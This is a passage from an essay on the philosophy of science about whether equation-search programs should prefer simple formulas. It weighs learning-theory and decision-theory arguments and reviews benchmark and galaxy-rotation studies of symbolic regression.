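In the yeast example, the exponential formula is the logistic formula with an infinitely high ceiling, so a slowdown could always appear after the latest reading. A researcher who prefers the simpler law reports exponential growth and changes theories once if growth slows. Suppose a second researcher reports logistic growth before there is any sign of a slowdown. If growth continues unchecked, the second researcher must eventually switch to the exponential law, or would never reach the truth about a culture like the one Richards kept renewing. If growth then slows, the second researcher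 must switch back, making two changes instead of the first researcher's one. With laws that have more hidden effects, someone who starts with the simplest law changes theories at most once per effect, but someone who assumes effects before they appear may have to change more often.

This argument is unusual because it concerns finding the truth rather than prediction, but its guarantee is modest. It provides no probability that the current theory is true and no estimate of how many changes remain. Following it at hour 6 would mean choosing the exponential law, which was about to fail. Applying it also requires agreement on what counts as one new effect, which depends on how the researcher describes the data. Norton classes such arguments as economy of search, a practical reason to try simple theories first rather than evidence that they are true. That seems right for a single dataset. An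 AI scientist that runs one analysis and publishes the result gets no benefit from Kelly's theorem, because it never makes the later corrections.

### Guarantees from learning theory

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a fitted rule will perform on new cases, provides a different argument. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) bases this argument on the size of the set of hypotheses a program may choose from.

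The theory measures that size by flexibility. For example, a set of rules might predict that a yeast culture will stop growing if its sugar is below some cutoff, with a different cutoff for each rule. Either prediction is possible for a single culture, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff can predict that, of two cultures, the one with more sugar will stop growing and the one with less will continue. A set's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way, so here it is one. The VC dimension can be very different from how many adjustable numbers the rules have. Rules that use a sine wave with one adjustable frequency have an infinite VC dimension, for much the same reason that Boué's one-number formula can fit any dataset.

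Let d be the VC dimension and m the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set has a true error rate that differs from its error rate on the examples by at most

c · √((d − ln δ) / m)

where c is a fixed constant. A smaller d makes this gap smaller, so performance on the examples is a better indication of performance on new cases. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants the guarantee has a reason to choose a simple set of hypotheses, whether or not the world is simple.

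A set can also be too simple to contain a good rule. Sterkenburg (2026), in the sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, therefore considers a method that searches many sets, ranked from simple to complex, and adds a larger penalty for rules from more complex sets. He compares it with searching the largest set without a penalty. Suppose there are 100 nested sets, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and δ is 0.05. The penalty nearly halves the guaranteed gap if the best rule is in the 25th set, and increases it by about 2 per cent if the best rule is only in the 100th. The penalty therefore risks a small loss for a much larger possible gain. One can also tell afterwards whether it helped, because a rule chosen from a simple set comes with a tight estimate of its error.

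This is a good argument for penalties in prediction, but it gives much less support to a search for laws, for three reasons. First, the guarantee depends on how flexible the set of formulas is, not on how long each formula is. A small set of very long formulas, fixed before anyone looks at the data, has the same guarantee as an equally flexible set of short ones. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978 and wrote that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". Second, the theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which isn't true when someone fits a formula to hours 0 to 6 and uses it to predict hour 18. Third, as Sterkenburg acknowledges, Kelly objects that the theory covers only "passive prediction". People act on their theories, and their actions can change the process that produced the data.

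### Unlimited data

The remaining defence is that an imperfect preference does no lasting harm. A Bayesian program multiplies its prior by the probability of the data, and as data accumulate, the data outweigh the prior. In the coin table, the evidence slightly favours "fair" at 60 heads in 100 but is 20 million to 1 against it at 600 in 1,000. Statisticians call a method consistent if it reaches the right answer with unlimited data.

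This holds only if the true law is among the candidates. SINDy cannot find a term that its library lacks, however much data it has. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a method will find the law quickly, and a finite dataset may be too noisy for any method to identify it. Consistency is a weak requirement. Sterkenburg describes a program that memorises every example and predicts zero for everything else. It is consistent whenever the possible cases can be put in a list, because it will eventually have seen nearly all the cases that matter.

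Consistency doesn't favour simplicity in particular either, since the influence of a prior that leaned towards long formulas would also fade as data accumulated. Formulas can be arbitrarily long and their probabilities must add up to one, so every prior must eventually give longer and longer formulas less and less probability. But a prior can still rank every 20-node formula above every 5-node one.

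### Simple in which language?

These defences all leave open what the program should count as simple, and for formulas the answer depends on the available symbols. The preference described earlier penalises each formula by its number of nodes times the logarithm of its number of distinct symbols. With two nodes and two symbols, tan(x) has a prior proportional to 1/2², or 1/4. With five nodes and four symbols, sin(x)/cos(x) has a prior proportional to 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024. The prior for tan(x) is therefore 256 times higher, although the two formulas are the same function.

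A program can merge such duplicates, but the problem returns when it compares different functions. By the same rule, x·sin(x) has a prior proportional to 1/81. If the program has the symbol tan, the tangent function has a prior probability 20 times higher than that of x·sin(x). Without that symbol, its prior probability is 13 times lower, even though there is no new evidence about the world.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen"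 would need a date to define "green".

Changing variables has the same effect on equations, without any odd words. For the yeast, let r = y/(665 − y), the ratio of the existing yeast to the room left for more. The two laws become:

- logistic: r = 0.0147 · e^(0.54t)
- exponential: r = 12 · e^(0.45t) / (665 − 12 · e^(0.45t))

A program that received r in place of y would find the logistic law simpler.

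Goodman's own answer was that people should trust the words that have worked well in past predictions. A prior learned from published equations does this automatically, and both are biased against new kinds of law. Sterkenburg instead avoids the problem by using VC dimension, which depends only on which patterns a set of hypotheses can fit and doesn't change when they are rewritten. This makes it a sounder measure than formula length, but it can't rank two individual formulas, as an equation-search program must.

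### No free lunch, and what fills the gap

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to rule out any general defence of simplicity. Suppose a program has to predict yes or no for three cases it hasn't seen, so there are eight possible sets of answers. If all eight are equally probable whatever the program has already observed, any method of prediction will be right half the time on average. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded in 1999 that for every field where the simpler hypothesis predicts better, there is another where it predicts worse.

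Critics of this conclusion object to weighting all continuations equally. If all continuations were equally probable, the past would carry no information about the future. The sun's having risen every day would be no reason to expect it to rise tomorrow, and there would be no reason to collect data. Later versions of the theorem drop the average and prove only that every learning program fails in some possible situation where another succeeds. Sterkenburg accepts this, and replies that his guarantee was always relative to a set of hypotheses that the user has some reason to choose. The theorems apply equally to every method, so they don't count against simplicity in particular, but they do prove that a preference needs support from outside the data.

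Sober has argued since the 1980s that this support comes from background knowledge, and that "simplicity" is a stand-in for it. Norton takes a similar view. According to Sterkenburg, Norton thinks fitting a curve works only when three choices match the facts: how errors arise, which variables and functions describe the system, and which kinds of curve to try first. For example, a biologist would have rejected exponential growth as a model for the seven early yeast readings at once, because nothing grows forever in a closed flask. Astronomers who preferred short laws for the planets succeeded partly because few forces matter at that scale.

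Sterkenburg replies that this treats every simplicity preference as an assertion about the world, when it can instead be a strategy, which is clever or stupid but not true or false. His bet on simple hypotheses does well if they are good and does little harm if they aren't. This answer is convincing for prediction but weaker for finding laws, because a failed bet may still produce a formula that predicts well within the range of the data, and then nothing in the result reveals the failure.

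### Declining to choose

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski questions the need to pick one hypothesis and criticises the tradition of using Occam's razor to choose among theories that fit the data equally well. Researchers could instead report what follows from all of them, usually as a range, and then use decision theory to choose an action.

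Suppose a brewer has only the first seven yeast readings and must promise a customer a certain amount for hour 10. The exponential law predicts 1,080 and the logistic law 509. A promise of 1,000 earns 10 if the brewer can keep it and loses 20 otherwise, while a promise of 500 earns 5 under either law. If the brewer promises 1,000 and the logistic law is true, the result is 25 worse than the best possible. If the brewer promises 500, it is at most 5 worse. A brewer who follows minimax regret, a common decision rule, therefore promises 500 without having to decide which law is true. A brewer who first picked the simpler law, the exponential, would have promised 1,000.

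The argument from unlimited data also has a limit. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss identification problems, which don't shrink as the sample grows. For example, more readings of a growth curve cannot settle whether alcohol or lack of sugar stopped the yeast. Only a different kind of data or a further assumption can. Dominitz and Manski also criticise Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of machine intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight. They see no good reason to think that a hypothesis is more probable because it is simple.

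Keeping every hypothesis doesn't give a useful range, because infinitely many formulas pass near all seven readings and together they allow any value at hour 10. The researcher has to exclude most of them. Manski would do this with credible assumptions, such as that the amount of yeast doesn't jump between readings, rather than with a general appeal to simplicity. This is an argument for equation-search programs to report several formulas, along with the assumptions that narrowed the list. Reporting several formulas doesn't replace finding the law, because a scientist needs to know what the rival mechanisms are to design the next experiment.

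### The cost of parsimony

A simplicity preference can also do harm. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A model can fit few possible patterns, or it can have few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. The two often go together, but quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, has many theoretical parts and still makes extremely precise predictions.

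Parsimony helps when the simplifying assumptions are right. Dubova and colleagues cite attempts to predict reoffending and the fortunes of poor families, where there is little evidence that complex models do better than ones with a few key variables. When the assumptions are wrong, a simple model can produce false findings. For example, some simple models of brain activity detect oscillations in signals that merely change slowly. Similarly, the estimated relationship between a LEGO set's price and the minimum age on its box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. Leaving out these variables can therefore reverse the sign of the estimate, not just make it less precise.

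A wrong model can also lead to uninformative experiments. In a computer simulation of scientific communities by Dubova and others, artificial scientists who chose experiments at random ended with better models than those who chose them to test, confirm or refute their current theories. Every scientist in the simulation had a model that was wrong in form, so the result may not carry over to fields with good theories. But an agent that prefers simple hypotheses and picks its own measurements could easily be relying on a wrong model to choose them.

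Very large models can predict well despite the traditional advice to avoid having more adjustable numbers than data points, which lets a model fit the noise. Dubova and colleagues give the example of polynomials fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line predicts badly, a cubic predicts well, a polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly again, and one of degree 1,000 predicts well. Researchers call this double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again. The usual explanation is that the fitting procedure tends to select smooth curves among the many that fit. If so, the example doesn't show that simplicity is unnecessary, because the models still favor simple curves as a side effect of the fitting procedure rather than through an explicit rule.

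Winsberg goes further in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*. Newton could ignore the atoms in a planet because they don't affect its orbit. In a folding protein, individual atoms, bonds and the surrounding water all matter at about the same scale, and no short set of laws leads from a protein's sequence to its shape. AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known proteins, predicts the shapes anyway. This is good evidence that science can succeed without a simple theory. It is weaker evidence about laws, because AlphaFold's success is in prediction. Similarly, the polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts the data well without revealing that a cubic produced them.

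### Short equations and understanding

Researchers who build equation-search programs often defend short equations on the different ground that people can interpret them. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reviewed this literature and found that most authors equate interpretability with sparsity, meaning few terms. One paper they quote calls its models "sparse and hence interpretable". Other authors call an equation interpretable if its behaviour over a wide range of inputs is easy to see, or if its terms have a known physical meaning.

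Rowan and Doostan argue that scientists want to understand the mechanism, and that this often doesn't require sparsity. A long equation can be clear if each term describes a known process. Scientists can also find a short, accurate equation before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. Kepler's laws, which researchers in this field often cite as an example to follow, described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

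Dubova and colleagues add that short equations aren't always easy to understand even as mathematics. In one experiment, academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a linear regression with a single variable.

Short equations are practical because a person can check them for impossible predictions, such as yeast that grows without limit. But a false equation can be as easy to inspect as a true one, so this advantage is not evidence that short equations are true. Rowan and Doostan also conclude that, if interpreting an equation means connecting it to known mechanisms, an equation from automated discovery that describes something truly new may not be interpretable at first, however short it is.

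### Which disputes evidence could settle

The theorems themselves are proved, so the dispute is over whether the theorems' assumptions hold in a given field. Experiments can test much of that, but they can't determine whether the right goal is truth or accurate prediction, or whether tan is a more basic symbol than sin.

If Sober and Norton are right, the same penalty on length should help where its symbols and variables suit the field and hurt elsewhere. Experimenters can test this by generating data from known laws of different lengths and kinds, then running a program with and without the penalty. They can also give a program the same measurements in two sets of variables, such as y and r for the yeast. If the program reports a different law, the difference comes from the choice of variables, not the data. They can compare flexible models with short equations by testing both outside the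 range of the original data or after changing the system, since a good fit to the original data doesn't guarantee good predictions there. And they can measure whether an agent that prefers simple theories chooses worse experiments than one that picks them at random.

It is much harder to find out how often nature's unknown laws are simple. The known laws are a poor sample because they are the ones that were short enough for people to find. Sterkenburg cites a textbook that makes a similar point about machine learning, where researchers may tend to ignore problems on which Occam's razor fails.

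## Tests on synthetic data whose true law is known

When experimenters generate data from a law they have chosen, they can vary the noise, the amount of data and the law itself to find out when imposing a preference for simplicity leads to the right formula rather than one that is short but wrong.

### When noise hides the law

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked how much noise makes it impossible to identify a law from the data alone. They ran the Bayesian program described earlier, which prefers the formula with the smallest description length. They called a law learnable from a dataset if no other formula the program sampled had a smaller description length.

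One experiment used a known formula with two input variables to generate 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. When the noise's standard deviation was below about 0.6, the true formula always had the shortest description. Above that level, another formula had a shorter description for some datasets, and above 2 this happened for virtually all of them. Beyond about 3, most of the formulas the program sampled were trivial or nearly so, such as a constant or a single variable. These trivial formulas appeared suddenly; the program sampled almost none of them at noise levels below 2.

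A comparison of description lengths explains why the winner is trivial. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and S the standard deviation of the law's own values over the measured range. A constant misses all the variation that the law explains, so it fits worse. But it needs fewer adjustable constants, and the prior gives it a higher probability. With N measurements and a law that has k constants, the law has the shorter description only while

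(N/2) ln(1 + S²/σ²) > Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N

Here Δ is the log prior probability of the constant minus that of the true law, in nats. The left side shrinks towards zero as the noise grows, but the right side stays the same, so at some noise level the constant must be selected over the true law. The selected formula is trivial because this prior gives the highest probability to formulas without any operations. A different prior would only change which formula has the highest prior probability and so replaces the true law when the noise is high.

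The table gives the noise level at which a constant overtakes a law with three adjustable constants, as a multiple of S.

| Measurements | Δ = 10 nats | Δ = 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 3.47 | 2.68 |

A law that the prior doesn't disfavour much can tolerate a lot of noise. With 100 measurements and Δ at 10 nats, the law stays ahead of the constant until noise makes up about three-quarters of the variance in the data. The simplicity preference helps to set this limit, because a law with a lower prior probability is lost at a lower noise level. More data compensate for this, as expected of a consistent method. The true limit may be lower than the calculated one, since a third formula can overtake the law before the constant does, but the two limits were close in the experiments.

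Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that beyond the transition no method can learn the law from the data alone. This holds on average for laws drawn from the program's own prior, as their two main test laws were. A researcher with other information could do better. For example, according to *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), *AI Feynman* was the only program reported to have recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a standard test dataset, and it checks the physical units of its variables. The obstacle in that dataset was the narrow range of the data rather than noise. Every coordinate of one body lies between 3 and 4 and every coordinate of the other between 1 and 2, so the formula can't be identified without the units.

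When the noise was above the transition, the program reported a constant or something close to it whichever law the experimenters had planted, so its output no longer tracked the truth. This failure could not be detected from its error on new data, which was about as small as the noise allowed both well below and well above the transition. Well below it, the program had the right law, and well above it, the noise was so large that a wrong formula added little to the prediction error. A small neural network trained on the same data predicted equally well at high noise. As the noise decreased, the network's error eventually stopped falling because it had to interpolate between the measured points, while the Bayesian program had found the exact formula.

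### Several formulas for the same data

Near the transition, some other formula often gives a shorter description than either the true law or the constant. Several different formulas may then describe the data about equally well, forming what statisticians call a Rashomon set. Predictions are also worst here relative to the noise, because the program often picks a wrong formula while the noise is still small enough for the mistake to matter.

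Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that in the low-noise phase the near-best formulas all resemble the true law. An experiment in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) illustrates this. The true law was the energy of an oscillator, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x². In one run without noise, the program's ten top-ranked formulas were all this law multiplied out.

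A user who doesn't know the law can therefore check whether the best ten formulas agree on its form. If they disagree, the data probably can't determine the form. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data can, because the best formulas also agree beyond the transition, where they are all constant.

### Programs that fail sooner

Widely used programs can fail to find the true law at noise levels where the data are still sufficient to identify it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from the straight line y = −2.3 + 4.1x, added noise, and ran PySR, with its default settings, and their own Bayesian program on the results. Both programs prefer simple formulas, and both found the line when there was little noise. At high noise, the Bayesian program sometimes returned a formula simpler than the line, but the loss of accuracy was small compared with the noise. PySR returned formulas that were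 far too complex, even with many data points.

Benchmarks that use many laws show the same weakness in genetic search. In *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), PySR and another genetic program, GOMEA, recovered almost none of the planted formulas once the data were noisy. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) tested programs on 14 equations from the Strogatz collection, which describe how systems change over time. With 10 per cent noise, the genetic program Operon's success rate fell from 86.4 to 5.0 per cent, while that of the pre-trained network RASR fell from 99.3 to 65.0 per cent. On a second set of laws, Operon's formulas grew from 70 to 89 nodes as it fitted the noise.

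Both papers present programs that compete with the ones that failed, so the comparisons may understate how well the older programs can perform. But RASR's results mean that data with 10 per cent noise still contained enough information to recover most of the laws. Operon's failure therefore came from its search or its way of choosing formulas, not from the limit that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues calculated.

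A stronger simplicity preference does not always help. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) reports that a SINDy threshold that helps recover the equations from clean data can hinder recovery when the measurements are noisy.

### Picking the true equation from a pool

A program can fail to recover the true law because its search never reached it, or because the search reached it but the program then chose another formula. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, studied the choice alone by removing the search. They took seven functions from earlier benchmarks and generated 100 noisy training points from each. They made rival formulas by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression, fitting the constants, and keeping the result only if it matched the training data better than the true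 formula did. For each function, they added the true formula to 100 such rivals and ranked the pool by several criteria.

Ranking formulas by description length worked best for finding ones that predict well. On six of the seven functions, the top-ranked formulas had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new points from the same range. The next table gives the rank of the true formula.

| Criterion | Rank of the truth for each function | Mean |
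|---|---|---|
| Description length | 8, 2, 2, 6, 4, 6, 8 | 5.1 |
| BIC | 7, 10, 5, 3, 2, 11, 4 | 6.0 |
| Akaike's rule | 13, 11, 5, 7, 7, 15, 4 | 8.9 |
| Training error alone | 77, 86, 91, 77, 26, 21, 54 | 61.7 |

Penalizing complexity helped, but no criterion ranked the true formula first for any of the seven functions, so a program that returned only its top formula would have been wrong every time. Description length gave the true formula the best average rank, although BIC ranked it higher on four of the seven. Soltani and colleagues also tried a criterion that estimates prediction error by refitting each formula to 200 simulated datasets. It ranked the true formula 32nd on average, perhaps partly because it favors nearly equivalent formulas that predict about as well.

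The design of the pool favours penalties on length. Every rival fits the training data too well, and most are probably longer than the true formula, because the replacement expressions could be up to ten levels deep. A formula that leaves out one of the true formula's terms will usually fit worse, which would keep it out of the pool. Too strong a penalty causes this kind of omission, so the test can show that a penalty is too weak but rarely that it is too strong. Even a rule that ignored the data and chose the shortest formula might have scored well.

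Description length still showed a sign of favouring simplicity too much on the sixth function, a ratio of polynomials, where it seems to have ranked down some longer formulas that captured the shape better. The test was also easier than usual, because Soltani and colleagues gave description length, BIC and Akaike's rule the true noise level and tested only one level. They cite an earlier comparison on 20 real datasets, using candidate formulas from actual searches, in which no criterion was reliable. Criteria that emphasised accuracy tended to overfit, and those that emphasised simplicity tended to underfit.

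Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2026) test penalties more fairly in *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression*, using each criterion to guide a genetic search that could produce competing formulas of any length. They planted five functions at two noise levels and ran ten searches for each combination. They counted a run as successful if its formula fit noise-free test data nearly perfectly, because the algebra software failed to recognise too many correct formulas for an exact check. With 100 data points and a standard method of fitting constants, 14 of 100 runs succeeded without a penalty and 30 with BIC. With another standard method, 5 succeeded without a penalty and 37 with BIC. So the benefit of a penalty is not confined to Soltani's pool. Billa and colleagues also cite evidence that a search guided directly by description length can settle too early on formulas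 that are too simple.

Their own method penalises unstable constants instead of length. It divides the data into five subsets that cover the inputs differently, fits a formula's constants to each subset, and scores the formula on all the data using the averages of those constants. The yeast culture shows why this can work. An exponential fitted to hours 0 to 6 grows at 0.45 per hour, but one fitted to hours 10 to 18 grows at only about 0.03, and the average of the two rates would fit neither period. The right formula fits every subset with roughly the same constants, so averaging hardly affects it. With 100 data points, this method succeeded in 26 of 100 runs without any penalty and in 43 with BIC. A length penalty apparently works partly by removing formulas that depend on one particular sample, and a program can test for that dependence directly.

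### Accurate curves, wrong reactions

The laws in these tests are single formulas, but in biology a law is often a set of reactions that affect one another. Different sets can produce nearly the same curves. Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SysBio-SR*, built a benchmark from 198 published models of biological systems, each with one to five changing quantities. For each system, they gave the programs 512 noise-free points simulated from one starting state, then tested whether the recovered equations could predict the system's behavior from a different one.

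They scored these predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than always predicting the average, and counted negative scores as 0. For 161 of the systems, they also compared the recovered reactions with the true ones using F1, which combines the share of reported reactions that are real with the share of real reactions that the program reported. An F1 of 1 means the two lists of reactions match, though their numerical constants may differ.

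Eleven methods took part, but only three of them output reactions, so the mechanism scores cover only those three:

| Method | R² from a new starting state | Mechanism F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive SINDy | 0.142 | 0.292 |
| SISR | 0.426 | 0.391 |
| KineSelect | 0.508 | 0.447 |

On Munz2009, a model of a zombie outbreak, several methods reproduced the curves almost perfectly, with R² near 1.0, but their F1 for the individual terms of the equations ranged from 0, meaning no true terms were found, to 0.67. Testing predictions from a new starting state did not reveal these errors either. SISR and KineSelect both scored 1.00 on that test, although their mechanism scores were 0.43 and 0.92.

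Accurate prediction with a low F1 was fairly common. KineSelect predicted 65 of the 161 systems with an R² of at least 0.90 from a new starting state, but its F1 was below 0.5 in 18 of those. Good prediction was still informative, since F1 averaged 0.66 among the 65, compared with 0.447 overall. In a model of the cell cycle, a substance disappears at a rate that rises steeply once its concentration passes a threshold. KineSelect replaced this rate with a linear and a squared term and still scored 0.993 on prediction, because the simpler terms behaved almost the same way over the concentrations in the test.

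The benchmark also gives unusually direct evidence about simplicity. KineSelect, which Rao and colleagues developed themselves, proposes sets of reactions, chooses a rate law for each reaction from a fixed library, and keeps an archive of candidates. A selection rule then picks one. The simplest rule takes the smallest model whose error is within some factor of the lowest error in the archive, so a larger factor means a stronger simplicity preference. KineSelect's own rule multiplies a score for fit by a score for simplicity. Applied to the same archives, the rules gave these averages:

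| Rule | Nodes | R² from a new starting state | Mechanism F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest within 1.05 times the lowest error | 125 | 0.598 | 0.323 |
| Smallest within 20 times the lowest error | 61 | 0.527 | 0.417 |
| KineSelect's rule | 62 | 0.508 | 0.447 |

A stronger preference for simplicity made the mechanisms more accurate but the predictions worse. The larger models evidently contained terms that improved the predictions but didn't correspond to real reactions. This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can help recover the true structure even where it reduces predictive fit, which is the opposite of what the argument from predictive accuracy would suggest.

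But the simplicity preference has to be the right strength. For KineSelect's candidates, raising the factor above 20 did not increase F1, while for SISR's the best factor was between 2 and 5. Finding these values required knowing the true reactions, and a different factor gave the best predictions. KineSelect's rule needs no factor, but its designers evaluated it on the benchmark they had built.

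How well the preference works also depends on the kind of law. KineSelect's F1 was 0.560 in the 95 systems where every reaction rate is proportional to a product of the amounts present, and 0.285 in the 66 systems that also contain rates that level off or switch on. KineSelect's rule counts such rates as extra complexity. Adding that count raised the average F1 but slightly lowered the F1 for those rates, by no more than about the variation between runs. With 10 per cent noise, KineSelect's overall F1 fell to 0.306, just below SISR's 0.317, possibly because KineSelect's larger library offers more wrong ways to fit noisy data.

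Rao and colleagues acknowledge that one simulated run per system may be too little data to distinguish the competing mechanisms. If so, no selection rule could reliably find the right one, and the remedy would be data from more starting states.

### Who chose the laws

Planted laws are usually short because of how people chose them. Rao and colleagues describe the two best-known collections. The AI Feynman database contains 120 equations, 100 of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The SRBench benchmark has 130 problems with known laws, 116 from that database and 14 from the Strogatz collection. Its designers left out three of the Feynman equations because they contain arcsin or arccos. Physicists had already selected the textbook equations for being short enough to teach.

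A program that prefers short formulas made of common operations starts with an advantage on tests whose true laws have that form. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues drew laws from their program's own prior, which is the extreme case because the preference matches the test exactly. KineSelect's library similarly contains the main kinds of rate law scored in its benchmark. These matches make it hard to separate the merit of a simplicity preference from the effect of the choice of laws, though they don't invalidate the results. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call benchmarks "inevitably limited and biased" and warn that methods end up overfitting them.

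Success rates fall as the laws get larger. In *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, RASR recovered 86.7 per cent of the noise-free problems with at most five variables but only 22.1 per cent of those with six or more. Operon's rate fell from 90.4 to 47.1 per cent. Averaging over a collection of mostly small laws would hide this decline.

Taking laws from published research, as SysBio-SR does, makes the test less artificial. But biologists wrote those models too, usually leaving out whatever they could, and the benchmark excludes systems with more than five changing quantities. A recovery rate on planted laws therefore estimates how often a program would find laws like those people have already written down. The rate applies to an unexplained dataset only if the unknown law is of that kind, which tests on planted laws can't establish.

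## Equations found in real measurements

Nobody chose the laws behind real measurements, but those laws are often unknown, so there is no answer to check a program's equation against. Some astronomical measurements are useful intermediate cases, because theory had already suggested formulas for them before anyone ran an equation search.

### A regularity in galaxies

Stars and gas in a spiral galaxy orbit its centre. A circular orbit of radius r at speed V requires an inward acceleration of V²/r, so astronomers can calculate the observed acceleration, g_obs, from the galaxy's rotation. They can also estimate the mass of the visible stars and gas and use Newton's law of gravity to calculate the acceleration that this matter should cause, g_bar.

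g_obs and g_bar roughly agree where accelerations are high. Below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, a hundred-billionth of the gravity at the Earth's surface, g_obs exceeds g_bar by a factor that grows as acceleration falls. On a graph of g_obs against g_bar, points from many galaxies lie close to a single curve, called the radial acceleration relation.

Most astronomers explain the excess by dark matter, which is invisible but adds to the gravity. The curve then depends on how galaxies formed, and the theory allows many shapes. The rival explanation is Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. It needs no extra matter in galaxies because it changes the laws of motion or gravity at low accelerations. MOND fixes both ends of the curve:

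- at high accelerations, g_obs = g_bar
- at low accelerations, g_obs = √(g₀ · g_bar)

Here g₀ is a new constant of nature, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. MOND doesn't specify the middle of the curve, and physicists have proposed several functions to join the two ends.

Because MOND predicts the ends of the curve, an equation search that assumes neither theory looks like a good test of it. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, ran one with exhaustive search and description length. They scored about 22 million functions of up to nine nodes on 2,696 points from 147 galaxies. With x for g_bar in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, and g_obs in the same units, the winner was

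g_obs = 0.84 · (|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x)

The table compares it with the standard choices. The double power law is a descriptive formula with an adjustable slope at each end. Lower numbers are better, and only the differences between them matter.

| Equation | Adjustable constants | Fit (nats) | Total description length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the search | 3 | −1,279.1 | −1,250.6 |
| Double power law | 4 | −1,252.3 | −1,216.1 |
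| MOND, "simple" function | 1 | −1,217.3 | −1,194.8 |
| MOND, exponential function | 1 | −1,212.8 | −1,192.7 |
| MOND, "standard" function | 1 | −939.5 | −907.5 |

The winning function's form and constants take about 6 more nats to state than those of the best MOND function, but it fits the data better by 62 nats. Under the scoring rule, it is therefore about 10²⁴ times more probable than the MOND function. It received 93 per cent of the total probability across all the functions searched.

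The winning function is nevertheless a strange candidate for a law of nature. As x falls towards 0.02, the predicted acceleration drops to 0.017, then rises again and levels off near 0.19. The top six functions all have such a kink, and Desmond and colleagues found nothing in the data that corresponds to it. They suspect that the size limit causes it, since a kink is the shortest way for a nine-node formula to change its slope abruptly. The description length was also still falling at nine nodes, which suggests the search stopped too early. At large x, the winning function approaches 0.84 · g_bar, which would make gravity 16 per cent weaker than Newton's law predicts unless astronomers have overestimated the visible mass.

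### The same search with MOND as the planted law

Few of the best functions had the low-acceleration behaviour that MOND requires, which might seem to refute it. Desmond and colleagues therefore checked whether their method would have found MOND's law if MOND were true. They kept the g_bar values and the sizes of the errors from the real galaxies, but calculated g_obs from the exponential MOND function,

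g_obs = g_bar / (1 − e^(−√(g_bar/g₀)))

with g₀ set to 1.127 in the same units. They added random errors to both quantities and ran the search again. To reduce the influence of chance, they combined ten such datasets and scaled the result to count as one.

Fifteen functions had a shorter description than the planted law. The best was 0.009 + 0.63x + √x, which has eight nodes and beat the law by 6.3 nats, making it about 540 times more probable by the scoring rule. The real measurements run from x = 0.0083 to x = 65, and the two formulas are hard to tell apart over much of that range:

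| x | Planted law | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0011 | 0.0101 |
| 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 1.639 | 1.639 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 662 |

Only one of the ten best functions became equal to g_bar at high accelerations, and only two followed a square root at the lowest accelerations. But near the lower edge of the data, all ten had about the slope that MOND predicts.

A second planted law included the effect that neighbouring galaxies should have on a galaxy's internal motions if MOND is true. That law has 59 nodes when written in the search's symbols, so a search limited to nine nodes could not have found it. Even on data generated from this law, its description was 130 nats longer than that of the top-ranked function. The standard functions ranked much as they had on the real galaxies.

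The MOND functions' lower ranking on the real data is therefore not evidence against MOND, since they would probably have ranked lower even if MOND were true. The top function's 93 per cent does not make it a new law of gravity either. The method fails Nozick's second condition here, because it would not report the law even if the law were true. Anyone who claims that the shortest good description of a dataset is the law behind it needs to show that the same search, given the same inputs and errors, can recover a law of that kind.

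This failure differs from the one at high noise, where a constant replaces the law. Here the top-ranked formula is nearly right across most of the data, which cover too narrow a range to show how it differs from the planted law. Desmond and colleagues conclude that adding more points of the same kind would not make the planted law rank first. Smaller errors would help, though less than a wider range.

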